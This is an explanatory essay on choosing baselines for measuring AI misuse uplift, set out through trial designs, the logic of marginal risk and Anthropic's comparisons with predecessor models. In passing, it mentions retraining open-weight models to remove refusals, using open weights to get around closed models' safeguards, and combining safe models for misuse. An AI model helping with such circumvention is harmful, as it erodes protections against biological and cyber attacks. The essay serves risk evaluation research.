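# Earlier and open-weight AI models as baselines for measuring misuse uplift

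## What a baseline is and why the choice changes the result

Misuse uplift is the extra help that an AI model gives a person who wants to cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups try to measure it, and their results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what protections. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do a task with the model and how well others do it with something else, which is called the baseline or comparator. Changing the baseline can change the measured uplift even when the model, the task and the participants' skill stay the same.

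*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways of assessing misuse: automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts probe a model for dangerous help) and human uplift trials. In a human uplift trial, a design borrowed from medicine, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which gets the model, or a control arm, which does not, and both arms attempt the same task. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, so a difference in success is evidence of what the model contributed. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safe stand-in, such as building a harmless virus by steps that a dangerous one would also require.

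A trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 shows why a control arm matters. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal experience of biology and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. One arm could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the other had only the internet. Four participants with LLMs completed the core tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Five in the internet-only arm also completed them, and the trial found no significant effect of LLMs on success from start to finish. Without the control arm, the four completions in the LLM arm could have looked like a warning. Hong (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did report weaker evidence of a benefit in the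 same data. The LLM arm had the higher success rate in four of five tasks, and Hong used a statistical model to estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people through the intermediate steps. A researcher who helped to run the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), also valued the control arm's result because experts had disagreed sharply about how far novices get without AI.

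*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions of "uplift." RAND, an American think tank, applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, with no human participants. The word also implies improvement, but a trial can find no effect or a negative one. For misuse, the useful definition is the gain in a person's success at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, over a stated baseline.

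For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies. The paper uses "control" for the comparison group inside one study and "baseline" for a reference point that lets readers compare results across studies or over time. In a trial the two are usually the same, since whatever the control arm gets is the reference point. When a developer compares a new model's test score with one from last year's report, however, there is a baseline but no control arm.

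### Models, safeguards and elicitation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Many developers keep the trained parameters, or weights, of such models on their own servers and sell access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces many of the risks of open-weight models to the control the developer gives up. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot watch them, and can retrain it until it no longer refuses requests. They can also pass on copies, which nobody can revoke.

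Safeguards limit misuse through refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, monitoring, and access restrictions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends testing a model both with and without safeguards, since a test without them approximates what an attacker gets after bypassing them. Both arms of a comparison should use the same safeguard setting. If the control arm uses an old model that still refuses and the treatment arm uses a new one that does not, the gap between the arms mixes the new model's greater ability with the effect of the missing refusals.

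Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through better prompts, added tools or further training. It can matter as much as the choice of model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a 2023 finding by Davidson and colleagues that single elicitation techniques could raise a model's benchmark scores to rival those of significantly larger models. Ordinary users often get far less from a model than it can do. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that LLMs working alone often outscored novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 difficult laboratory questions, novices with LLMs scored 28%, while recent LLMs alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have read photographs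 of a failed experiment. A study will underestimate a new model's uplift if it elicits that model poorly, and overestimate it if it elicits the comparator poorly.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Uplift concerns success at a task, while risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success does. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as a difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total amount. As a hypothetical example, if the yearly chance of some kind of attack is 1.2% after a model's release and would have been 1.0% under the baseline, the absolute risk is 1.2% and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their total probability,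 but evaluators can still make a meaningful comparison between two situations. This is part of the argument for judging a release only by the risk it adds.

Marginal risk, like uplift, depends on the baseline, and published definitions tend not to specify one. Kapoor and colleagues measure the marginal risk of open-weight models against either closed models or older technology such as web search, and the two comparisons can produce very different results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a model with heightened marginal risk as "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". In 2026, those tools include AI models that nobody had in 2023.

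### The possible baselines

Five comparators recur in studies and company policies, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison group has | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No-AI baseline | Internet search only | How much does the model help someone who would otherwise use no AI? |
| Fixed baseline | The tools of a past year, such as 2023 | How much easier has the task become since that year? |
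| Predecessor baseline | The developer's last frontier model | What does this release add to what the same company already offers? |
| Rival's model | A competitor's current model | What does this release add to what an attacker could get from another company? |
| Open-weight baseline | The best model that anyone can download | What does this release add to help that nobody can now withdraw? |

Williams and colleagues also mention a "human" baseline, in which evaluators compare a model's performance with that of people on the same task. This comparison can show whether a model has reached expert skill, but it does not by itself show how much better a novice does with the model's help.

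The boundaries between baselines can be unclear. "The tools of 2023" may mean search engines alone or search engines plus that year's chatbots. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, treats 2023-level technology as an example of a "pre-AI" baseline, one without modern AI systems, whereas Williams and colleagues describe a comparison with the models available in 2023. The paper's "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Predecessors, rivals' models and open-weight models all belong in the post-AI category.

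### A worked example

Suppose researchers run a trial with four arms, in which everyone attempts the same safe stand-in for a harmful task. In this invented example, 20% succeed with internet search, 40% with the best open-weight model, 45% with the developer's previous frontier model, and 50% with the new model.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Difference | Ratio |
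|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Best open-weight model | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |
| Previous frontier model | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 1.11 |

A developer can truthfully report that its new model makes success two and a half times as likely, raising it from 20% to 50%. From the same trial, it can also report that the new model adds five points to the 45% its last model gave, and call the effect negligible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 10% increase on a single dimension, such as accuracy, as a change that evaluators might detect without its being significant. The step from 45% to 50% is an 11% increase, which is near that mark, while the step from 20% to 50% is a 150% increase.

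Of the 30 points that separate the new model from internet search, 25 were already there with the previous model, and the release added the other 5. The ratio of the previous model to search (2.25) times the ratio of the new model to the previous one (1.11) gives the ratio of the new model to search (2.5). Comparing the new model only with its predecessor therefore omits 25 points. If the next release adds another 5 points, its developer can call that negligible too, so risk can grow over many releases without any single increase looking large.

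Which row describes the added danger depends on what would-be attackers would otherwise use, which is an empirical question. If all of them would have used the open-weight model, the release gives them 10 points. If half would have used it and half would have relied on search, the average gain is 20 points, which is not in any row of the table.

The choice between reporting a difference and a ratio can also distort a result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of people succeed at a harder task with search and 4% succeed with the new model. The ratio is 4, compared with 2.5 for the easier task, but the new model adds only 30 successes per 1,000 people who try, compared with 300 for the easier task. A reader who sees only the ratio will think the harder task is more alarming. The difference alone could lead a reader to dismiss the 3-point increase, even though it quadruples the number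 of successes, which may be what matters where a single success could kill many people.

Studies often report uplift as a ratio, which doesn't show the baseline rate. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which could mean a rise from 5% to about 21% or from 20% to about 83%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of past studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, which lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for its Claude Sonnet 4. If both ratios use the same control group, Opus 4's uplift is 2.53 times for people who have no AI and about 1.5 times (2.53 divided by 1.70) for people who already have Sonnet 4.

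*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting an effect both in its original units and as a standardized measure such as an odds ratio, with a confidence interval. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures. A 50% success rate therefore means odds of 1, a 20% rate means odds of 0.25, and the odds ratio between them is 4. The same comparison is also a difference of 30 points and a ratio of 2.5 between the success rates, so a careless reader could take the odds ratio to mean "four times as likely". The guidelines also offer a template for stating results, which includes a slot for the counterfactual, meaning what the comparison group had. A developer can remove most of the ambiguity by publishing the success rate in every arm, since readers can calculate any of these figures from those rates. Readers would still need to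 know how precise each rate is, and it takes many more participants to tell 45% from 50% than to tell 20% from 50%.

### Why post-AI baselines came into use

Internet search has been the usual baseline in studies of biological and cyber misuse, including the Active Site trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues. It described the alternative well enough when few people had a capable AI model, but it no longer describes what many people have. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that AI tools are now part of everyday work, so researchers struggle to define a realistic control condition without them. One interviewee noted that patients in the control arm of a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, while participants in an internet-only arm can easily open a chatbot. To prevent this, interviewees suggested measures such as restricted laptops or blocking sites on the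 network. Researchers must now enforce an internet-only arm, and its participants work under conditions that few people outside the trial share.

Comparators also become outdated quickly. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while Active Site was running its trial. Paskov and colleagues warn that as open-weight models improve, a study that keeps an old baseline risks comparing a model with conditions that no longer exist. Raman and colleagues think that comparing a new model with other available LLMs can be more informative than comparing it with the web when judging what its release adds. They do not want this to be the only comparison, partly because a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model that serves as the baseline, while an open-weight model stays available permanently.

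Evaluators still use internet search as a baseline because comparing against it shows how much help AI gives in total. But developers often don't state which kind of baseline they use, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that their safety policies are inconsistent in specifying it. A reader told that a new model poses "little marginal risk" may then be unable to tell whether the model adds little to a search engine or only little to last year's model.

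## The argument for counting only the added risk

The argument for judging a release by the risk it adds developed during a dispute over open-weight models. By 2023 some large laboratories offered their strongest models only through their own services, while Meta and others published weights for anyone to download. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some upcoming highly capable models would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They compared open release with structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and people use the model only through a service that the developer can filter and monitor. They reasoned that open release tends to be riskier because the developer permanently gives up that control.

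Kapoor and colleagues, writing in February 2024, thought that researchers disagreed so sharply about the risks of open-weight models partly because they were examining different parts of the problem under different assumptions. In biology, for example, open-weight language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Researchers who consider only this will call the models dangerous, while those who start from the fact that the same kind of information is on the public internet will be much less worried. Kapoor and colleagues also cited two studies in which the language models of the time gave people no significant gain over internet access in finding the information they would need for a biological attack, and they added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack.

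### The six-step framework

To make such disagreements visible, Kapoor and colleagues adapted a practice from computer security called threat modelling, in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how. An evaluator who follows their framework takes six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including how the misuse would work, who would attempt it and what resources they would have.
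2. Establish how much of this risk society already faces without open-weight models.
3. Establish which defences already exist, whether technical (such as spam filters) or legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and the existing defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against any new risk, with new defences or altered old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

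Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on tailored scam emails, cybersecurity (Seger and colleagues, 2023), disinformation and biosecurity, had no evidence of marginal risk. An incomplete study can't show on its own that open-weight models have increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that it isn't necessarily flawed.

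The framework can find high marginal risk as well as low. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to automated tools for finding software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be low, since attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that malicious users were succeeding with them. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open-weight image models let people with no skill produce them, and users could easily get around any guardrails. The cybersecurity conclusion concerned the models of early 2024, and it explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. Applying it to a later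 model requires checking those assumptions again.

Kapoor and colleagues' framework lets evaluators compare a release with a hypothetical baseline, such as a more restricted release of the same model, instead of the world as it stands. This comparison holds the model's ability constant and varies only who can use it and how, so the added risk depends on how well the restricted version's safeguards work. They wanted evaluators to examine those safeguards instead of assuming that a closed release is safe.

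Suppose again that 20% of people succeed with internet search and 50% with a new model, this time assuming the new model has no safeguards. If safeguards on a restricted version would hold success to 25%, publishing the weights adds 25 percentage points. If people get around the safeguards so easily that 48% succeed, publishing adds 2 points. If another company's open-weight model already lets 40% succeed, safeguards on the new model can't keep success below 40%, because anyone who is refused can use the other model. Publishing the weights then adds at most 10 points. If the open-weight model were as capable as the new one, publishing would seem to add nothing.

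### The argument in five premises

In its holders' terms, the argument for releasing a model in that last situation runs as follows:

1. A release is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. A comparable model is already available.
3. Would-be attackers know of that model and can switch to it cheaply.
4. Two such models used together help an attacker no more than one.
5. Society's defences stay the same whether or not the release goes ahead.

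Therefore the release adds little risk, and nobody has much reason to object to it on that ground. The last four premises are factual claims that together support the conclusion that the release adds little risk. The first premise is a claim about responsibility, and it implies that what matters is how much risk the release adds.

Anthropic and OpenAI both used this kind of reasoning in the safety frameworks in force in October 2025, when Williams and colleagues analysed them for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit. Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from Anthropic relaxing its own would be small. OpenAI wrote that such a rival would limit how far OpenAI's safeguards could reduce risk. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitively reasonable, since a company may well ask why it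 should spend money on protections that make the world no safer.

Williams and colleagues then set out three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival model. They doubt all three conditions, which correspond to the third and fourth premises.

| Condition | What would have to be true | Verdict |
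|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the rival's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | Bad actors can move to it with little friction | Questionable, though costs are probably low in most cases |
| No complementarities | Using both models gives bad actors no extra benefit | Unlikely |

### Is a comparable model available?

A developer can test this premise most easily against an open-weight model, which it can download, modify to remove refusals and test on the same tasks as its own model. A rival's closed model is much harder to judge. Williams and colleagues warn that a company relying on its rival's public statements may get an incomplete picture, scores from tests that don't match its own, or exaggerated claims. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined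 whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

A comparable model must also be usable for harm, so the developer has to know how strong the rival's safeguards are. Companies keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't infer all of them from a model's responses. Two companies may also reach similar protection by different techniques, so a rival may have an equivalent to a safeguard it appears to lack. Williams and colleagues think companies lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

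A company that overrates a rival model's ability or underrates its safeguards will wrongly conclude that a comparable, poorly protected model is already available. The opposite errors could make a developer more cautious than it needs to be. But Williams and colleagues expect companies to be biased in favour of their own products, and competitive pressure to reinforce that bias. Companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could give them better evidence than published scores.

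An older and a newer model can have comparable average scores on a set of biology questions even if one of them is much better at the single step where most novices fail. If that step is what stops attackers, comparable averages are weak evidence that the older model can substitute for the newer one.

### Would attackers switch?

Williams and colleagues doubt the awareness condition because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. An attacker who doesn't know which model would help most may use the best-known one, even if it is less capable. If that model's developer weakens its safeguards, the attacker becomes more likely to succeed, although a "riskier" model was already available.

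This means that a release can add risk without adding any ability. Suppose that a new model and an existing one are equally good, that a fraction *s* of attackers would have found and used the existing one, and that the rest would have relied on internet search. If all of them use the new model once it is out, the average rise in success is

(1 − *s*) × (success with the model − success with search).

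With success rates of 50% and 20%, the release adds no risk when *s* is 1, because every attacker would have switched. The success rate rises by 6 points when *s* is 0.8 and by 15 points when *s* is 0.5. A developer who tests only the two models against each other will find no difference between them in any of the three cases. To know which case applies, the developer would need evidence about attackers' behaviour, which is much scarcer than benchmark scores. A company that defends its release by naming a rival's dangerous model also tells attackers where to find that model.

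On switching costs, Williams and colleagues are less sceptical. They think the costs are probably low in most cases, but that moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can be relatively expensive because of the computing power and technical work involved. Seger and colleagues gave reasons in 2023 to expect this barrier to fall, noting that more people were learning to run and retrain models and that guides were appearing online. They estimated that training Llama 2 70B, then Meta's largest open-weight model, had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while a user could run it on rented hardware for about $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few answers from a model, so the high cost of running one at scale may be no protection.

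Kapoor and colleagues note that commercial hosts will run open-weight models for customers, which spares attackers much of the technical work. But hosts know which models their customers use, so developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to find hardware and set up the model, and one with little technical skill may prefer to stay with a familiar chatbot.

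As open-weight models become cheaper to run, the absolute risk from those already published rises, but the marginal risk of publishing another similar model shrinks. Seger and colleagues treated cheap access as a reason to worry about publishing capable models, since more people could misuse them. In the marginal-risk argument, cheap access is reassuring, because the more easily attackers can use an existing model, the less a new one adds to the risk.

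### Using two models together

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse combinations of models at much higher rates than any single model, even when each model is safe by itself. They concluded that developers who test models one at a time will miss part of the risk. The effect grew as the models in the combination improved, so they expected it to keep growing. Williams and colleagues rely on this work when they call the "no complementarities" condition unlikely to hold.

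Seger and colleagues describe another way one model can make another more dangerous. Researchers had used the weights of open models to find ways around the safeguards on several companies' closed models. An open-weight model can add risk without being capable of serious harm itself, because it can help people get past the safeguards on a stronger model.

An existing model therefore reduces the marginal risk of a release when attackers would use it instead of the new one, and can increase that risk when they would use it alongside the new one. Evaluators can account for this by giving one group in a trial the models already available and the other group those models plus the new one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of people succeed with an existing open-weight model, 50% with the new model alone and 60% with both. An evaluator who compares the new model alone with the existing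 one will report a gain of 10 percentage points, although the release has added 20.

This also means that marginal risk can change after release. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, since a later release by anyone could create a new one. A company that correctly finds little added risk in March may have to revise its finding in September because of a model that somebody else published. If the company's own model is open-weight, the company can't withdraw it at that point.

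### Do defences stay the same?

Some defences work regardless of how an attack was produced. Email filters can catch a scam message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such messages may add little risk that existing defences can't handle. Kapoor and colleagues didn't assume that existing defences would be enough, so their framework covers those in one step and possible new ones in another.

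Other defences fail when the volume of misuse is too high. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which may overwhelm law enforcement even though investigators already deal with such material. In such cases, a new model with the same abilities as an old one can still cause harm by increasing the amount of material. A test of whether the new model can do something the old one can't would miss this harm.

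New models can also help defenders. By early 2024, Google was using language models in VirusTotal, its malware-detection service, to help explain what suspicious code does, and researchers were using them to widen the coverage of tools that search software for flaws. If defenders gain more from a release than attackers do, its marginal risk could be negative. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would usually happen with highly capable models. They acknowledged that publishing ordinary software has tended to help defenders, because many people can find and fix flaws. But flaws in AI models take longer to study and are harder to fix, and a developer can't make people who downloaded an old version update it.

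They also thought that society might later become resilient enough for developers to publish a model that was too dangerous to publish at first. A model released after defences have caught up adds less risk than the same model would have added earlier. An evaluator who compares two models without considering what else has changed will miss this difference.

### Blame when many parties contribute

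The factual premises might all hold in some cases. Whether a developer is then free of blame depends on the first premise, that a developer is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without the release.

People judge some risks by comparison with what already exists. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle, named for its French initials, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues point out that it is much less usual to use a less careful competitor as the reference. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

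Critics of marginal-risk reasoning have made a similar objection using a hypothetical laboratory. It does gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more transmissible or more harmful, and its security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers learned that another laboratory was just as careless, few people would accept this as a reason for them to carry on.

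The arithmetic supports that reaction, but it doesn't refute the first premise. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%. The second laboratory adds 0.99 points of that, almost as much as the first. Over a year, the chance is about 11.4% with one laboratory and 21.4% with both. Someone who counts only added harm should therefore condemn the second laboratory too, and would be mistaken to call its contribution small because the total is already large.

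Williams and colleagues give a similar example for loss of control over AI systems, in which two models that each carry a 1% chance of disaster could together carry about twice that. Accidental harm to users, such as bad health advice, also tends to grow with the number of people exposed. Misuse risks don't always add up this way, because an attacker who already has one adequate model may gain nothing from a second. Williams and colleagues report that biosecurity researchers sometimes make a similar distinction. When several laboratories already work with a virus, these researchers may consider the risk from one more to be relatively low, but see work on a new pathogen as creating a new risk. Those laboratories, however, operate under strict regulatory oversight, unlike AI developers.

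GovAI's own analogy is a harder case for the argument. A worker spends his career in five asbestos mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. No single company's precautions would have saved him, because he would still have been exposed at the other four mines, so each company's marginal contribution is zero. Yet the five companies together caused the disease, and he would have escaped it if at least four of them had protected him. If a party is to blame only for harm that would not have happened without it, none of the companies is to blame for his illness.

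Courts in some jurisdictions reject that result and hold every company liable, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues raise the case as a possible legal risk for AI companies but don't give a full legal analysis. The analogy is imperfect, since a mine owner exposes its own workers directly, while a developer's model leads to an attack only if a criminal chooses to use it. That difference may reduce a developer's share of the blame, but it doesn't answer the objection to the general principle, because the mine owners' argument that they are blameless doesn't depend on a criminal's choice.

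### What a developer controls

Supporters of the argument can reply that a developer decides only about its own release. It can't recall another company's open-weight model, and if attackers already have an equally useful one, withholding its own prevents nothing. Withholding a model for no gain in safety also gives up the benefits of open weights, which Kapoor and colleagues say include scientific research, competition and outside scrutiny. The reply is strong as advice to one company that can't change its situation. The asbestos case doesn't refute this reply, because the case doesn't show that a sixth mine owner could have saved the worker.

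However, the situation is fixed only if the other developers have already acted. Suppose three developers are each deciding whether to release a model that would be enough for some kind of attack, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one such model comes out is 99.2%. If one developer holds back, the chance falls only to 96%, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. Each developer can make this calculation correctly and conclude that its own release hardly matters, even though the chance would be zero if all three held back.

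A government that can set rules for all three developers can't treat any of their releases as the baseline, because it is deciding on all of them. The same is true of the developers if they can reach an agreement. Even a developer acting alone may influence the others, who can cite its model as the comparable one already available when they make their own decisions.

The reply also does not settle whether the total risk is tolerable. Anthropic acknowledged this in part in its 2025 policy. It promised that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to reduce it. Under that policy, the added risk from one release was a separate question from how much risk society should accept, which was for the government to decide.

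Kapoor and colleagues had already said that their framework gives no way to weigh the marginal benefits of releasing a model against the marginal risks, and that it does not account for what society loses if a developer withholds one. It also covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of. Reducing some risks requires several parties to act together, as when model developers need social media platforms to help suppress abusive images. An evaluator can use the framework to identify that need, but somebody still has to get the parties to agree.

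## Comparing a new model with its predecessor

A developer's previous model is the easiest AI baseline to use because the developer can test it directly, with safeguards on or off, which it can't do with a rival's closed model. If the old and new models attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, the comparison can reveal a jump in ability that calls for closer study. The developer can also use the comparison to check whether earlier findings still apply and whether safeguards that worked on the old model still work on the new one.

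Comparing a new model with its predecessor doesn't show whether the predecessor was safe. If evaluators have good separate evidence that the old model is far below a dangerous level of ability, a new model that performs about as well is probably far below it too. Anthropic reasoned this way in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report published with the model. An expert who questioned Opus 4 about the design of biological weapons found it about as capable as Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was a long way from ASL-4, Anthropic's threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. The conclusion about Opus 4 therefore depends on the earlier assessment of Sonnet 3.7 being sound.

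If a developer can't show that the predecessor was below a risk threshold, similar results for the new model leave the same doubt. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower ASL-3 threshold, which concerns help for people with basic technical training, so it applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution. In August 2025 it released Opus 4.1 with the same protections because the improvements were incremental, according to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025). The comparison supported keeping the protections but didn't establish whether Opus 4 had needed them.

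A small gain can also matter if the old model was already close to a threshold. Anthropic had judged that the risk would stay acceptable if participants with a model scored no more than 2.8 times as well as those with only the internet. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as well, up from 1.53 times with Sonnet 3.7. A further gain of 0.3, less than a third of the gain between those two models, would have put a successor above 2.8.

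### Human trials with an earlier model as one arm

In the fullest version of this design, researchers randomly assign people to the new model, the earlier model or internet search, and run all three arms at the same time. The gap between the two model arms estimates what the release adds for people who already use the older model. Comparing the model arms with the search arm measures the total help from AI and helps show whether the task can detect it. If both model arms clearly beat the search arm but score alike, the task can detect help from AI and the new model probably adds little. If neither beats the search arm, the task may be unable to detect uplift.

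Anthropic has published most of the known examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a published trial for Anthropic but none for the other six, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic originally chose internet search as its control because the internet was the most easily accessible alternative to a model. In later reports, it also included results for earlier models alongside those of the search group.

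| New model | Task | Participants | Internet search | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Groups of 8 to 10 | 25% | Sonnet 3.7: 1.53 times search, in an earlier round | Sonnet 4: 42%; Opus 4: 63% |
| Opus 4.5 | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | 10 with the model, 11 with search | About 0.34 | Opus 4: 0.498; Sonnet 3.7: 0.403 | 0.668 |
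| Opus 4.6 | Novel biological workflows | 20 in total | About half the model group's score | Opus 4.5: no significant difference from Opus 4.6 | About twice the search group's score |
| Opus 4.6 | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | 10 with the model, plus a search group | Score not in the written results | Opus 4.5: 0.61; Opus 4: 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mythos Preview | Protocol for reconstructing a virus | 12 with the model, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 with search | Significantly worse than Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6: 6.6 critical failures | 4.3 critical failures |
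| Mythos Preview | Scenario for a biological catastrophe | 10 with the model | No search group described | Graders judged results consistent with earlier models | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |

In the Opus 4 trial, participants had up to two days to draft plans, which the consulting firm Deloitte graded. All participants made critical errors. Sonnet 3.7 was tested in a previous round, and Anthropic reported its uplift based on Deloitte's updated rubric so that a change in grading would not be mistaken for a change in ability. If the two rounds were otherwise alike, Opus 4's uplift (2.53) was about 1.65 times Sonnet 3.7's (1.53).

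Anthropic ran no human trial for Opus 4.1, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists only automated biology tests. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a harder task, in which PhD-level biologists wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte's rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make a protocol useless.

People with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, against 0.498 for people with Opus 4, which looks like a 34% improvement. But the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the search group from its own trial and reported an uplift of 1.97 times for Opus 4.5 and 1.82 times for Opus 4. Dividing each model's score by its uplift gives the search groups' scores, about 0.34 with four days and 0.27 with two. The new model's advantage over its predecessor is then

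(0.668 ÷ 0.34) ÷ (0.498 ÷ 0.27) ≈ 1.97 ÷ 1.82 ≈ 1.08,

or about 8%. This calculation assumes that extra time raises scores in the same proportion with and without AI, which neither trial tested. It does, however, show how much the search group matters. Anthropic had said in advance that an uplift above 2 would be an important signal of rising ability. Measured against the two-day search group, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 2.4. Against its own search group it fell just short.

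For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic repeated the virus task with a three-day limit. Participants averaged 0.52, worse than the 0.61 that Anthropic gave for Opus 4.5, and made an average of 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5. The new model may have been less helpful, or having one less day may have hurt its users. Anthropic had originally reported 0.668 for Opus 4.5 and didn't explain the lower figure in its later account of the trial. Using the score from the older system card would make the decline 0.15 instead of 0.09.

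In a separate trial, 20 molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours writing reports on novel biological workflows, some with Opus 4.6 and some with search alone. The Opus 4.6 group scored about twice as high. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, though a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

Anthropic's trial for Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, came closest to the full design. The Anthropic system card lists a control group of six people with only the internet, ten people with Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview, along with five runs in which Mythos Preview worked as an agent without a human. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, the Opus 4.6 group 6.6 and the agent runs 4.0. An online summary of the card, *Section 2*, gives overall scores of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for the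 agent runs. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures, so the new model improved the average more than the best result.

Two details weaken the comparison between the models. The Opus 4.6 group has the same size and the same average number of failures as the one Anthropic reported in February, which suggests that Anthropic reused the earlier results. If so, nobody randomly assigned participants to one model or the other. Anthropic also describes the trial's version of Mythos Preview as "helpful-only", meaning without its harmlessness safeguards, but doesn't describe the Opus 4.6 version that way. If Opus 4.6 could refuse some requests, refusals may explain part of the gap.

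Anthropic also changed the threshold. For Opus 4.5, it had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. In the Opus 4.6 system card, it lowered the limit to 1.8, arguing that this better represents the obstacles people face when they turn a written protocol into laboratory work. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, above both limits, but Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old one. Anthropic's reason for the change is plausible, since a protocol with four critical failures still fails, but a reader who sees only the new limit would not know that Mythos Preview's score fell below the old one.

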